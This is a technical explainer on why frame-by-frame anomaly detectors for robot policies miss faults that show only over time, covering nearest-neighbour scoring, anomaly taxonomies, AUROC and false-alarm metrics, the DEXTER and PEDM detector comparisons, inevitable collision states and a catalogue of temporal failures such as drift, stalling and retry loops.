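# Why frame-by-frame anomaly detection misses robot behaviour that is only anomalous over time

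## What a single-frame detector checks and what counts as a temporal anomaly

Anomaly detection in robotics means noticing, while a robot is working, that its behaviour has departed from normal operation. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) traces the general problem back to 19th-century statistics. It describes the obvious approach, which is to define a region that contains the normal data and treat anything outside it as an anomaly. It also explains that this is hard because the edge of the normal region is blurry, normal behaviour changes over the years, and examples of anomalies are scarce.

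Many robots now run on a policy, a learned program that turns observations into actions. A policy can behave unpredictably in out-of-distribution situations, meaning those unlike its training data, and it usually can't detect them. Engineers therefore add a monitor, a second program that checks the robot's behaviour during the run and raises an alarm when it detects a problem. The simplest monitors judge one instant at a time. They work well when something looks wrong at that instant, but badly when a robot moves through ordinary positions without making progress or performs the right steps in the wrong order, because no single instant shows the fault.

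Suppose a robot arm picks up a cup from a table and puts it on a shelf while a monitor observes it 10 times a second for 60 seconds, producing 600 frames. A frame is everything the monitor receives at one instant, which may be a camera image, joint readings, or both. The state is the full physical condition of the robot and its surroundings at that instant, and a frame shows only part of it. For example, a photograph of a half-open gripper doesn't show whether it is opening or closing, or whether the cup is full. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of states and actions in one run.

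Current policies usually plan several actions at a time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The policy plans a short sequence of actions, called an action chunk. The robot executes only the first part of the chunk, and the policy then plans again from new observations. If the cup arm ran at ten actions a second, planned 20 actions and executed 10, it would plan two seconds ahead each time and discard the second half of each plan.

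### From camera image to alarm

In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) built a single-frame detector, a monitor that scores each frame using that frame alone. Their robot arm has a camera on its wrist and reaches for a door handle. They collected 3,700 images of the arm working normally, including some taken while a person steered it to add variety. A neural network then turned each image into a vector of 2,048 numbers. The network was a standard image-recognition model they had trained further on the robot's own images, without labels.

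The encoding step matters because raw images are hard to compare meaningfully. A small change in lighting alters almost every pixel, even when nothing relevant has happened. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) cite this difficulty with high-dimensional inputs as the reason researchers often measure distance between learned features instead.

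During a run, the detector encodes each new image x as a vector f(x) and looks for the closest vector z in the stored normal set Z. The distance between the two is the anomaly score, a number that grows as behaviour departs from normal runs:

s(x) = min over z in Z of ‖f(x) − z‖

The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, Santhanam and colleagues labelled 692 further images by hand, a fifth of them anomalous. They tried each observed distance as the threshold and kept the one with the best F-score, which balances the share of anomalies caught against the share of alarms that are correct. The best threshold was 29.7. This value is specific to that setting; for a second task, with a different robot, the best threshold was 50.0.

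On 467 new images, the detector caught 82.3% of the anomalous ones, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. That works out to 79 of 96 anomalous images flagged correctly and 28 of 371 normal images flagged by mistake.

Other systems follow the same procedure with a different distance measure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) includes a version that works on vectors from inside the policy and averages the distance to several nearest neighbours. A common alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a new vector lies from the mean of the normal vectors, allowing for their spread. Engineers set the threshold using calibration runs, which are successful runs set aside for this purpose. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compares each frame in these runs only with frames from other runs. Otherwise, a frame's nearest neighbour would be a tenth of a second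 away in its own run, so every distance would be tiny and the threshold would be far too low.

Detectors of this kind are good at spotting changes in appearance. Santhanam and colleagues' system reacted to a hand or an object in front of the handle. They coupled it to simple recovery moves (pause, shift slightly, start again). In 20 runs with deliberate disturbances, the arm succeeded in 15, compared with none without the detector and recovery moves. In the second task, placing an apple-like ball in a bowl, successes rose only from 12 to 15 out of 25, which is too few runs to prove much. On the cup arm, this kind of detector looks promising for catching a blocked camera, an object that has fallen into the workspace, or a stranger in view.

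The detector raised false alarms on motion blur and missed a collision between the gripper and the door handle. The researchers suggest adding force or sound measurements for such cases. That miss has little to do with time, since a force sensor might register the impact in a single reading. The evidence of a retry loop, however, is in the sequence of frames. The formula above has no term for the previous frame, so reordering the images would leave every score unchanged.

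### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Later surveys have largely kept the division of anomalies that Chandola and colleagues set out in 2009.

A point anomaly is a single reading that stands out from all the others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Transfer Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives the example of a sudden spike on a machine's pressure gauge. In the cup run, a hand covering the lens would cause one.

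A contextual anomaly is a reading that would be normal in another context. In an example from Chandola and colleagues, a temperature of 35°F is normal in winter but anomalous in July. *MSAD* (2025), a study of how to choose between detectors, states explicitly that the anomalous value stays inside the normal range. Similarly, an image of the open gripper above the cup on the table is normal at second 5, when the arm is about to grasp, but anomalous at second 55, when the cup should be on the shelf.

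A collective anomaly is a group of readings that are abnormal together, though each may be normal alone. Chandola and colleagues show a heart recording in which an ordinary low value lasts too long. *Challenges in anomaly and change point detection* (2022) describes a faulty sensor that stops updating and keeps reporting the same valid number. The cup arm produces a collective anomaly if its gripper repeatedly closes on the cup, slips off and reopens for forty seconds, even though any one of those frames could come from a normal grasp.

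A temporal anomaly can involve as few as two readings. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that reports two successive speeds, each within its limits, that differ by more than the car could accelerate in the time between them. The same check works for the arm. Suppose the gripper may move at up to 1 metre per second and can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second squared. One frame reads 0.1 metres per second and the next, a tenth of a second later, reads 0.9. Both speeds are within the limit, but together they imply an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, so either the sensor is wrong or something has struck the arm.

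Subtracting each speed from the next, though, turns the anomaly into a single extreme number that any threshold would catch. Whether a fault counts as "point" or "collective" therefore depends partly on what the engineer chose to measure. The subtraction is easy here because the right comparison is known and spans two frames. Nobody can write down such a simple subtraction for a cup run that has gone wrong over half a minute. Chandola and colleagues left techniques for collective anomalies out of their survey because they considered those techniques so different from the others.

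Roboticists need the term "temporal anomaly" to mean behaviour whose single frames all look normal but whose sequence does not. This definition does not quite match the usual division into point, contextual and collective anomalies. In *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Boggia, Teixeira de Lima and Malaescu (2025) class contextual anomalies as point anomalies, since only one instant is at fault, but they mention that some researchers group them with collective anomalies because both depend on what came before and after. The second grouping is more useful to someone building a monitor. Boggia and colleagues also say that the instants of a collective anomaly *often* look normal, so some sequences may also contain a few odd frames, which a single-frame detector may catch by luck.

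### Unusual, hazardous, failed

Distance to the nearest normal frame measures unfamiliarity. The people who install a monitor mostly care whether the robot will hurt someone or break something, and whether it will finish the job. A robot can easily produce unfamiliar frames while working safely and successfully, or familiar frames while causing harm or failing, as shown by four versions of the cup run in which the monitor receives only camera images.

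| What happens | Unusual state? | Hazardous course of events? | Failed task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague walks through the background; the cup reaches the shelf | Yes | No | No |
| The arm follows its usual path far too fast; the cup reaches the shelf | No | Yes | No |
| The arm hovers over the cup until the 60 seconds run out | No | No | Yes |
| The arm drops the cup, which shatters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

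The first row describes a practical nuisance. In *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) warn that a robot can repeatedly behave anomalously without ever failing, and that the resulting false alarms overload operators and reduce their trust. Römer and colleagues tested several monitors on robots facing altered objects and layouts, some of which the policies could handle. One monitor, which scored how far an observation lay from clusters of familiar ones, flagged 76% of the successful runs.

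Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, distinguish harmless anomalies, such as a fly on the table, stray screws or a passer-by, from failures, such as a spilled cup or a dropped soldering iron. When they counted harmless anomalies as normal, the share of normal frames that their detector correctly left unflagged dropped by 23% on the soldering task. They then asked a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, whether the anomaly in each flagged image threatened the task. With this filter, the system caught 85.8% of failure frames and raised no alarm on 74.8% of the others. The filter helps with harmless anomalies but not with the second and third rows of the table, where no single image is unusual enough to be flagged. Rolland and colleagues concede that when correctness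 depends on earlier actions, as in pressing buttons in a set order, a monitor must model time explicitly.

Work on current policies also supports the third row. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) points out that some failures come from a policy whose plans contradict one another, with no obvious visual anomaly.

Hazard is the hardest column to define, partly because it can build up. Gupta and colleagues use the example of redlining, or running a car's engine at the top of its range. A moment of redlining may be fine, but the longer it lasts, the more likely something is wrong. They propose that a monitor track how long a risky state lasts or how often it occurs. Sinha and colleagues focus on the robot and argue that engineers should judge the whole system's competence over time, not just how one learned component handles an odd input.

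### Scoring the monitor itself

To test a monitor, somebody labels a set of runs as anomalous or normal and compares the labels with the alarms. The true positive rate is the share of anomalous runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it does so. With TP, FN, FP and TN for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, the formulas in Özdemir and colleagues' survey are:

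true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

If the cup arm's monitor raises an alarm in 17 of 20 anomalous runs and 4 of 80 successful ones, its detection rate is 85% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Runs that complete the task dangerously need a separate label, because otherwise a correct warning about one would count as a false alarm.

Errors are counted per run, and one false flag is enough to interrupt the robot. Santhanam and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 28 of 371 normal images, about 7.5%. At that rate, a normal cup run of 600 frames would contain about 45 false flags. Blurred frames come in bunches, so the errors wouldn't be spread evenly across runs. Still, a frame-level error rate that seems tolerable could mean an alarm in nearly every successful run.

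Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false alarm rate, so comparing two monitors at one threshold each can mislead. The AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds, and it equals the chance that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, with ties counting half. For example, if three anomalous runs score 9, 6 and 4, and four normal runs score 5, 3, 2 and 1, the anomalous run scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

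Published AUROC values depend on what counts as a "case" and on where the detector is tested. Rolland and colleagues treat each frame as a case. Their detector scored 0.705 on a collection of ten household and industrial tasks and 0.867 on soldering, while a rival method that tries to reconstruct each image scored 0.499 on the ten tasks, which is no better than chance. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tests a nearest-neighbour detector much like the one described above on surveillance video. Its AUROC fell from 0.707 on the dataset that supplied the normal frames to 0.505 across datasets, and a Mahalanobis version fell just as far. The study attributes the drop to the encoding, which had captured the look of a particular scene. Surveillance video differs from robot video, but it would still be risky to move the cup arm to another kitchen without collecting new normal frames.

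AUROC also doesn't measure when the alarm comes. Detection delay is the time from the start of the anomaly to the alarm. If the arm begins to dither at second 35 and the monitor sounds at second 41, the delay is six seconds. Römer and colleagues instead report the time from the start of the run to the alarm, divided by the maximum length of a run. For the dithering arm, with a maximum of 60 seconds, that gives 41/60, or 0.68. Their method averaged 0.30 over the failed runs it caught, but that average may be low partly because some faults began early.

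## Why a single-frame score cannot see order, persistence or timing

A single-frame detector computes the score s_t = g(x_t), where x_t is the frame at time t and g is a fixed function. In Santhanam and colleagues' system, g is the distance to the nearest stored image, but it could also be the output of a much larger network. The argument below holds for every g because it depends only on g taking one frame as input.

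Shuffling the 600 frames of a recorded successful cup run doesn't change any frame's score, so the maximum score and the share of frames above the threshold also stay the same. If the monitor raised no alarm on the original recording, it raises none on the shuffled version, even though the cup now jumps between table and shelf several times a second.

Statisticians shuffle a series of measurements to test whether it has any structure in time. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) explains that shuffling keeps the distribution of values but destroys any correlation between one moment and another. An analyst computes some quantity on the real series and on many shuffled copies. If the real value doesn't stand out from the shuffled ones, that quantity gives no evidence of structure in time. The set of single-frame scores can never give such evidence,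 because shuffling the frames doesn't change it.

A real arm can't teleport a cup, but it can produce the same frames in a different order. Suppose the monitor receives only whether the gripper is open (O) or closed (C), and compare two short stretches:

O O O O C C C C

O C O C O C O C

In a grasp recorded over eight frames, the gripper is open for the first four and closed for the last four. A gripper that can't hold on to anything alternates between open and closed over the same number of frames. Both sequences contain four open frames and four closed ones, so no single-frame score can tell them apart. Counting the changes between consecutive frames separates them, because the grasp has one change and the failing gripper has seven.

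Persistence is a slightly different problem because a stall changes the mix of frames. An arm that normally hovers over the cup for one second produces ten hovering frames, and an arm that stalls there for forty seconds produces 400. Counting the frames would reveal the stall, but g gives the 400th hovering frame the same score as the first. A monitor that uses the count has to carry it from one frame to the next, which makes it a temporal monitor. The score also can't reflect timing, because g doesn't take time as an input. An open gripper above the cup gets the same score at second 5 and at second 55.

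### Two signals with identical single readings

A fault can lie entirely in the order of the readings, as a numerical example shows. Suppose the monitor receives one number per frame, the gap between where the arm's wrist should be and where it is, scaled so that its variance in a healthy arm is 1. Assume that this error is white noise when the arm is healthy, with each reading drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.

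In a second arm a worn joint sticks, so the error lingers. Each reading is 95% of the previous one plus a small fresh draw:

x_t = 0.95 x_(t−1) + 0.312 e_t

Here e_t is white noise with variance 1. The factor 0.312, the square root of 1 − 0.95², keeps the variance of x at 1, because 0.95² × 1 + 0.312² = 1. Theiler and colleagues use the same scaling to generate artificial series with a chosen variance and correlation.

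Any single reading from the worn arm now has the same distribution as one from the healthy arm. A detector that flags every error larger than 3 in either direction flags 0.27% of the readings from each arm, or about 1.6 per 600-frame run. No other single-reading rule does better, because whatever values it flags, both arms produce them equally often.

Counting runs instead of frames makes the comparison worse. In the healthy arm, flags occur independently, and about 80% of runs contain at least one. In the worn arm, they come in bunches because a large error tends to stay large for a while. The same average number of flags is therefore concentrated in fewer runs, and by a rough calculation, under half of the runs contain any. This detector would interrupt the healthy arm more often than the worn one.

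The lag-one correlation measures how closely each reading follows the one before it. With m as the mean of the readings in a window, it is:

r = Σ (x_t − m)(x_(t−1) − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

Over a window of 50 frames, or five seconds of the cup run, r is near 0 for white noise, with a standard error of about 1/√50, or 0.14. For the worn arm, r is around 0.85, about six standard errors from zero. This is a little below the true 0.95 because short windows tend to underestimate strong correlation. A threshold of 0.5 would rarely flag a healthy window and would catch nearly every faulty one. Because r is calculated from the products of neighbouring readings, shuffling the worn arm's 50 frames brings it back to about zero.

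### The DEXTER experiment

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, ran almost this comparison in simulation. Their policies had learned by trial and error with a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). They criticised earlier tests for using either fresh random noise at every step or a constant change such as altered gravity. Many real faults are neither, such as a smudge on a camera lens, which in their example produces a run of readings that are all wrong in a related way.

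The experiments used three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and reaching for a target with a simple arm (Reacher). Each policy was first trained with uncorrelated noise in the system, so that noise itself was normal. At a random moment in each test run, the noise became correlated over time, with a coefficient of 0.95. Each noise value depended on the value one step earlier in one version and two steps earlier in the other. The noise corrupted only the policy's observations in some tests and altered the simulated state itself in others. In another test, the observation consisted only of the noise.

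The main baseline was PEDM, then the leading detector for this kind of problem. It uses a group of neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its anomaly score is the prediction error. Nasvytis and colleagues also tried two changepoint detectors, which are statistical methods for finding when the properties of a data stream change.

DEXTER, the detector Nasvytis and colleagues built, uses the last ten steps. For each coordinate of the state, it computes many time-series features, including the number of peaks, the median, the correlation at several lags and measures of frequency content. It passes these to an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random places and counts how many splits it takes to separate one point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. DEXTER then averages the scores over all coordinates. Nasvytis and colleagues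 chose a broad mix of features instead of the correlation alone because an engineer usually won't know in advance what the fault will look like.

The table gives AUROC values for the bare noise and for medium-strength noise on the policy's observations. The medium-strength noise cut the reward by about a quarter.

| Test | Correlation at | PEDM | Better changepoint detector | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
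| Bare noise | one step | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Bare noise | two steps | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Cartpole | one step | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Cartpole | two steps | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Acrobot | one step | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Acrobot | two steps | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Reacher | one step | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Reacher | two steps | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 18 tests with noisy observations and in 11 of the 12 tests where the noise altered the simulated state. On Reacher, however, several of those 11 results were close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.70.

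This experiment may have a flaw. If the correlated noise was also larger than the uncorrelated noise, single readings would have revealed the change, and DEXTER's success would be weaker evidence that it uses order. Nasvytis and colleagues state that they changed only the correlation and kept the magnitude constant. However, their formula for the noise has no shrinking factor like the 0.312 above. As written, the formula gives a variance about ten times as large once the noise becomes correlated. On the noise alone, scoring each reading by its size would then reach an AUROC of 0.81 without using order.

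The results suggest that the variance stayed constant. In the bare test, PEDM had trained on noise in which the current reading does not help predict the next, so the best it could learn was to predict the same spread of values every time. Its error therefore measured only how far the new reading lay from the usual range, which makes it effectively a single-frame score. A tenfold rise in variance should have raised that score well above chance, but PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50, as the shuffling argument predicts for noise of constant variance.

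The Reacher rows support the same conclusion. PEDM, which compares each frame with the next, did well when the correlation linked neighbouring frames but no better than chance when the correlation skipped a frame. Larger noise would have shown up in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. A detector that compares only adjacent frames has a limitation similar to that of a single-frame detector, because it misses any pattern in which every adjacent pair looks normal.

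Even the 0.84 may overstate PEDM's performance. The study counts an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8 because it treats scores that drop after the change as being as informative as scores that rise. Correlated noise makes the next reading more like the current one, so PEDM's errors on Reacher probably became smaller when the fault began. If so, an ordinary monitor that sounds an alarm only when the score is high would have missed the fault.

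DEXTER's longer view was a disadvantage when the disturbance was large and sudden. When the researchers applied a severe external force on Cartpole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.0 and DEXTER 0.56. With a running total added to each detector, PEDM raised the alarm after 1.1 steps on average, while DEXTER took 200 steps, the length of the whole episode. The researchers suggest using both methods together, which seems right for the cup arm too, because a ten-step window is poorly suited to detecting a sudden bump to the table.

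### DEXTER on other faults

In November 2026 a second group, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, compared fifteen detectors, including DEXTER, on six simulated tasks in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. One was their own new detector, which measures how probable each transition is. They did not repeat the correlated-noise experiment, so their results neither confirm nor overturn it, but they did independently test several other faults.

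Nasvytis and colleagues compared scores before and after the fault within a single run, which can mislead if scores drift upwards during a normal run. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each score after the fault began with the score at the same step of a matching run without the fault. When they applied the earlier method to runs with no fault, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM, appeared to detect a fault. DEXTER did not, which is some reassurance about its original results.

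Averaged over the four faults that the researchers could apply in every task, PEDM reached 0.917 and DEXTER 0.905. These averages are weak evidence of how well the methods detect changes in order, because three of the four faults corrupt individual readings directly, by adding noise, setting readings to zero or shifting them to a new range. Even the Mahalanobis distance from normal states reached 0.827.

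One of the remaining faults is close to the shuffling argument. It shuffles the values of some state coordinates over time, each coordinate separately. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, DEXTER scored 0.886 and PEDM 0.932, against 0.600 for the Mahalanobis distance. That single-frame score is above chance because separate shuffling can pair the height from one moment with the tilt from another, a combination that no normal run contains. On a simulated humanoid with 45 readings, such impossible poses are easy to spot, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.906 to DEXTER's 0.757. DEXTER examines each coordinate on its own, so it does not test whether the combination is possible. A fair test of blindness to order would shuffle whole frames, which keeps the readings from each moment together.

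In the observation delay fault, the monitor receives the current action together with the state from up to ten steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues tested this fault on only two of the tasks, LunarLander and a simplified version of the video game Breakout.

| Detector | Input to the score | LunarLander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | one state | 0.504 | 0.482 |
| Density estimate | one state | 0.509 | 0.481 |
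| DEXTER | window of states | 0.508 | 0.639 |
| DEXTER with running total | window of states and earlier scores | 0.570 | 0.720 |
| PEDM | state, action and next state | 0.733 | 0.540 |

The single-state detectors perform at chance, as expected. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, an earlier description of the same test framework, that a delayed state is still a normal state. The LunarLander state already includes the craft's velocity and rate of rotation, so adding speed to the frame doesn't help here.

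PEDM's 0.733 is better explained by its access to the action than by an advantage of short memory over long. Apart from the splice where the delay begins, a delayed stream of states is a normal stream played late, so every ten-step window of it matches a window from a normal run. The states are inconsistent only with the commands, because the policy fires an engine and the recorded craft doesn't respond yet. DEXTER doesn't use the commands, so a longer window would not have helped it much. A monitor for the cup arm should therefore record what the policy told the arm to do as well as what the arm did.

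Breakout reverses the ranking, and it's less clear why. Each observation is a stack of four small images, compressed at random into 128 numbers. The player's action moves only a small paddle, so a late image may conflict only slightly with the command. That would explain PEDM's weak result, but not why DEXTER rises to 0.639. Because the two tasks disagree, they don't show that either approach is generally better at detecting delay.

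Computing time matters as well. DEXTER typically took about 18 milliseconds to score a step, but it took up to 117 milliseconds on Breakout's 128 numbers. PEDM typically took 0.2 milliseconds. The cup arm's monitor has 100 milliseconds per frame, so it could compute DEXTER's features in time for a handful of joint readings but not for a detailed encoding of the image.

### When one complete state is enough

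The shuffling argument applies to frames, which show only part of the robot's state. Some dangers that seem to involve time are properties of a single state, and a detector misses them only because the frame omits the relevant part of that state.

The standard example comes from collision avoidance. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle doing 100 km/h two metres from a wall. It hasn't touched anything, but it can no longer stop or turn in time. At zero speed the region is just the wall, and it grows with the square of the speed.

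Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, works this out for a robot moving along a straight line. From speed v, with a maximum braking rate a, the robot needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / 2a

The cup arm is limited to a speed of 1 metre per second and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If the second limit also applies to braking, the gripper needs about 17 centimetres to stop from full speed and about 4 from half speed. If it is 10 centimetres from the edge of the shelf and moving straight at it, it will hit the shelf at full speed but can still stop at half speed. Camera images of the two situations could be practically identical, apart from some motion blur. A frame that includes the joint speeds is enough to tell them apart without earlier frames.

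If the obstacle is moving towards the robot, the robot has to stop and then back away at least as fast as the obstacle approaches. Fraichard's formula then becomes (v + w)² / 2a, where w is the obstacle's speed. For a hand coming towards the gripper at half a metre per second, the distance needed grows from 17 centimetres to about 38. Judging the frame now also requires the hand's speed, which is harder to obtain than the arm's.

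Single-state checks are still hard. Fraichard argues that a safe robot must consider its own dynamics and how other objects will move, with no time limit, because a collision can always lie just beyond the last moment considered. The robot can't tell from the current state of a person's hand where the person will move it next. Even with perfect predictions, the calculation is hard. LaValle notes that there is no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is doomed, and *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations are either far too cautious or fail to guarantee safety. A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't attempt the calculation, but given joint speeds, it might still flag a fast approach to the shelf because normal runs contain nothing like it.

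### When the monitor needs the past

A single complete physical state is enough to judge whether a collision is inevitable, because what can happen next depends only on that state, the robot's later actions and chance. How the robot reached that state makes no further difference. But whether the arm has been stuck in place for half a minute depends on the past, and two runs can reach exactly the same physical state even though the arm has been stuck that long in only one of them.

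Suppose the arm has to show the cup to a barcode reader before putting it on the shelf. If it skips the reader, the final state of the arm, cup and shelf is the same as in a correct run, so no camera or joint sensor, however precise, can detect the missing step from that state. Similarly, an arm that has hovered over the cup for thirty seconds may have the same position and zero speed as one that has just arrived. To detect either fault, the monitor needs a record of earlier states. *TIMID* (2026) argues that robotics has paid less attention to this kind of fault, and that existing monitors assess how a robot performs an action, not when or why.

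To detect a loop from a single frame, a monitor would have to simulate the policy and the world forwards until the state came round again. This would work if both were perfectly predictable, because an arm that returned to exactly the same state would then repeat the same movements for ever. But many current policies choose actions partly at random, and a policy halfway through an action chunk is following a plan that the physical state doesn't contain. It is much simpler to record that the gripper has already closed on the cup six times.

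Engineers can often avoid a full temporal model by adding a few numbers to the frame. The table lists the smallest addition that would expose each of several faults in the cup run, assuming the images look normal.

| Fault | Addition to the frame |
|---|---|
| The gripper approaches the shelf too fast to stop | Speed |
| The gripper is still open above the cup at second 55 | Elapsed time |
| The cup reaches the shelf without passing the barcode reader | Task-stage flag |
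| The arm hovers over the cup for ten seconds early in the run | Time since the last progress |
| The gripper closes, slips and reopens six times | Count of attempts |

Speed also distinguishes an opening gripper from a closing one, and it would reveal a recording played backwards. It is little help in detecting stalls, because a healthy arm also stops briefly before a grasp. It doesn't reveal a retry loop if each attempt is a normal movement at normal speed.

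Elapsed time helps a monitor most when every run follows much the same schedule. Mittag and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing each of their detector's scores with what was normal at that step, instead of with one standard for the whole run. Accuracy barely improved, with AUROC rising by 0.009, but alarms came about 16 steps sooner. Elapsed time is less useful if successful cup runs finish anywhere between second 30 and second 55. At second 40, a working arm might still be reaching for the cup or might have finished, so the monitor has to accept nearly every frame as normal. A slow but successful run could also trigger a false alarm.

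A task-stage flag records which steps the robot has completed. It can reveal a skipped step, and it could reveal an attempt to place a cup that the arm never picked up. It doesn't reveal repeated failures within one stage, because the flag stays the same throughout. Another part of the system also has to detect that the cup passed the reader and record it in the flag, so the complete monitor is temporal even if its last step scores a single frame.

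The same is true of a monitor from November 2026, whose extra numbers are more general. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) starts from features inside the policy that are either on or off at each step. For each feature, the monitor records whether it is on now, how much of the time it has been on over short, medium and long windows, and how often it has switched. A weighted sum turns these numbers into one score. In one failed run, a feature's switching rate rose while the arm hovered above the table.

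In both eight-frame stretches at the start of this section, the gripper is open half the time. The switching rate is one change in seven transitions for the grasp and seven in seven for the failing gripper. Once the switching rate is included in each frame, an ordinary threshold can separate the two. But the engineer must decide beforehand to measure switching, and over how many frames.

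## Listing the behaviours the monitor must catch

Building or auditing a monitor starts with a written list of the temporal anomalies that matter for the robot, because engineers can't choose which counts or timers to add to the frame until they know which faults to look for. Each entry needs a time scale, which is how long the behaviour must last before it differs from normal operation, and the time it takes to do harm. If the harm comes before the difference appears, no monitor will help, and the engineer has to change the robot or the task.

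Recordings of the robot's own failures are the best source for the list. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the policy controlling a simulated robot through 50 household chores, and the researchers sorted the errors into ten categories. Two of these, halting midway and doing sub-tasks in the wrong order, are temporal anomalies.

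### Six kinds of temporal anomaly

The times in this table are rough assumptions for the cup arm and for a small mobile robot that carries cups between rooms.

| Behaviour | One frame | A longer stretch | Time before harm | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Robot a few millimetres off its path | The error keeps growing in one direction | Seconds near an edge, otherwise minutes | Hazardous near people or edges |
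| Jitter or switching between plans | Normal movement to the left or right of an obstacle | The direction reverses several times within 3 seconds | 1 to 5 seconds | Hazardous |
| Stalling | Arm hovering over the cup | Nothing changes for 10 seconds | A minute or more | Suboptimal |
| Endless retrying | Gripper closing on the cup | The same attempt fails three times in 20 seconds | A minute or more | Suboptimal |
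| Wrong order or too early | A normal step | An earlier step is missing or unfinished | From half a second to minutes | Either |
| Gradual wear | A normal movement | The movement is slower than it was hundreds of runs ago | Weeks or months | Suboptimal until a part fails |

**Slow drift** often begins with small errors in the robot's estimate of where things are. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes drift to the accumulation of these errors and reports that offsets of less than a centimetre cause failed grasps. If the cup arm drifts by 1 millimetre per second, it moves only 0.1 millimetres off course between frames, which ordinary sensor noise would hide. After ten seconds it is a centimetre off and will probably miss the cup. Mobile robots can drift much further. In *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*,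 Maimone, Cheng and Matthies describe a 19-metre stretch of driving on a slope by NASA's rover Opportunity. By the end, the position calculated from wheel rotation and motion sensors was nearly 5 metres from the one measured with the cameras.

**Jitter** is more urgent. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy that could pass an obstacle on either side but keeps switching between the two. The paper separates such erratic failures, which need fast detection, from failures to make progress, which can be detected later. But Seligmann and colleagues point out that policies also replan during successful runs and that only persistent replanning suggests failure. The list should therefore define jitter as several reversals within a few seconds.

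**Stalling** is common in some tasks. *Failing Forward* (2026) sorts 424 failures by root cause, and in 96 of them (22.6%) the robot attempted no action. Healthy robots also stand still at times, so stillness alone doesn't count as stalling. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on real robots, counts "no action" as a failure only when the task requires movement, which would exclude an arm waiting for someone to take their hand off the shelf.

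**Endless retrying** dominated the failures in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026), which tested four policies on a cheap tabletop arm. Of 320 trials, 181 failed, and 171 of those contained what Yu and Qiu call a repetition loop. Their definition includes oscillating movements, so some of these cases would count as jitter here. The arm also has loose joints and imprecise motors, and a better one might well loop less.

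A second attempt is often reasonable, however, so an alarm at the first repeat would interrupt many good runs. Suppose a healthy arm picks up a cup on 80% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. It would fail its first three attempts in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of runs. If each attempt takes six seconds, about 18 seconds of failed attempts would be good evidence of a fault. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a badly placed cup stays badly placed, so the engineer should check the figure against recorded runs.

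**Steps can happen in the wrong order.** In one case from Rasouli and colleagues, the robot picked up an object in each hand and then had to open a cabinet. A robot can also start a step before the previous one has succeeded. Yu and Qiu's policies often continued after a failed grasp as if it had succeeded. This mismatch between the assumed and actual state of the task appeared in 130 of the 181 failed trials. A faulty monitor can cause the same problem. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (2025), a vision-language model sometimes classified a bag resting on the edge of a table as correctly placed, and the robot moved on to the next step.

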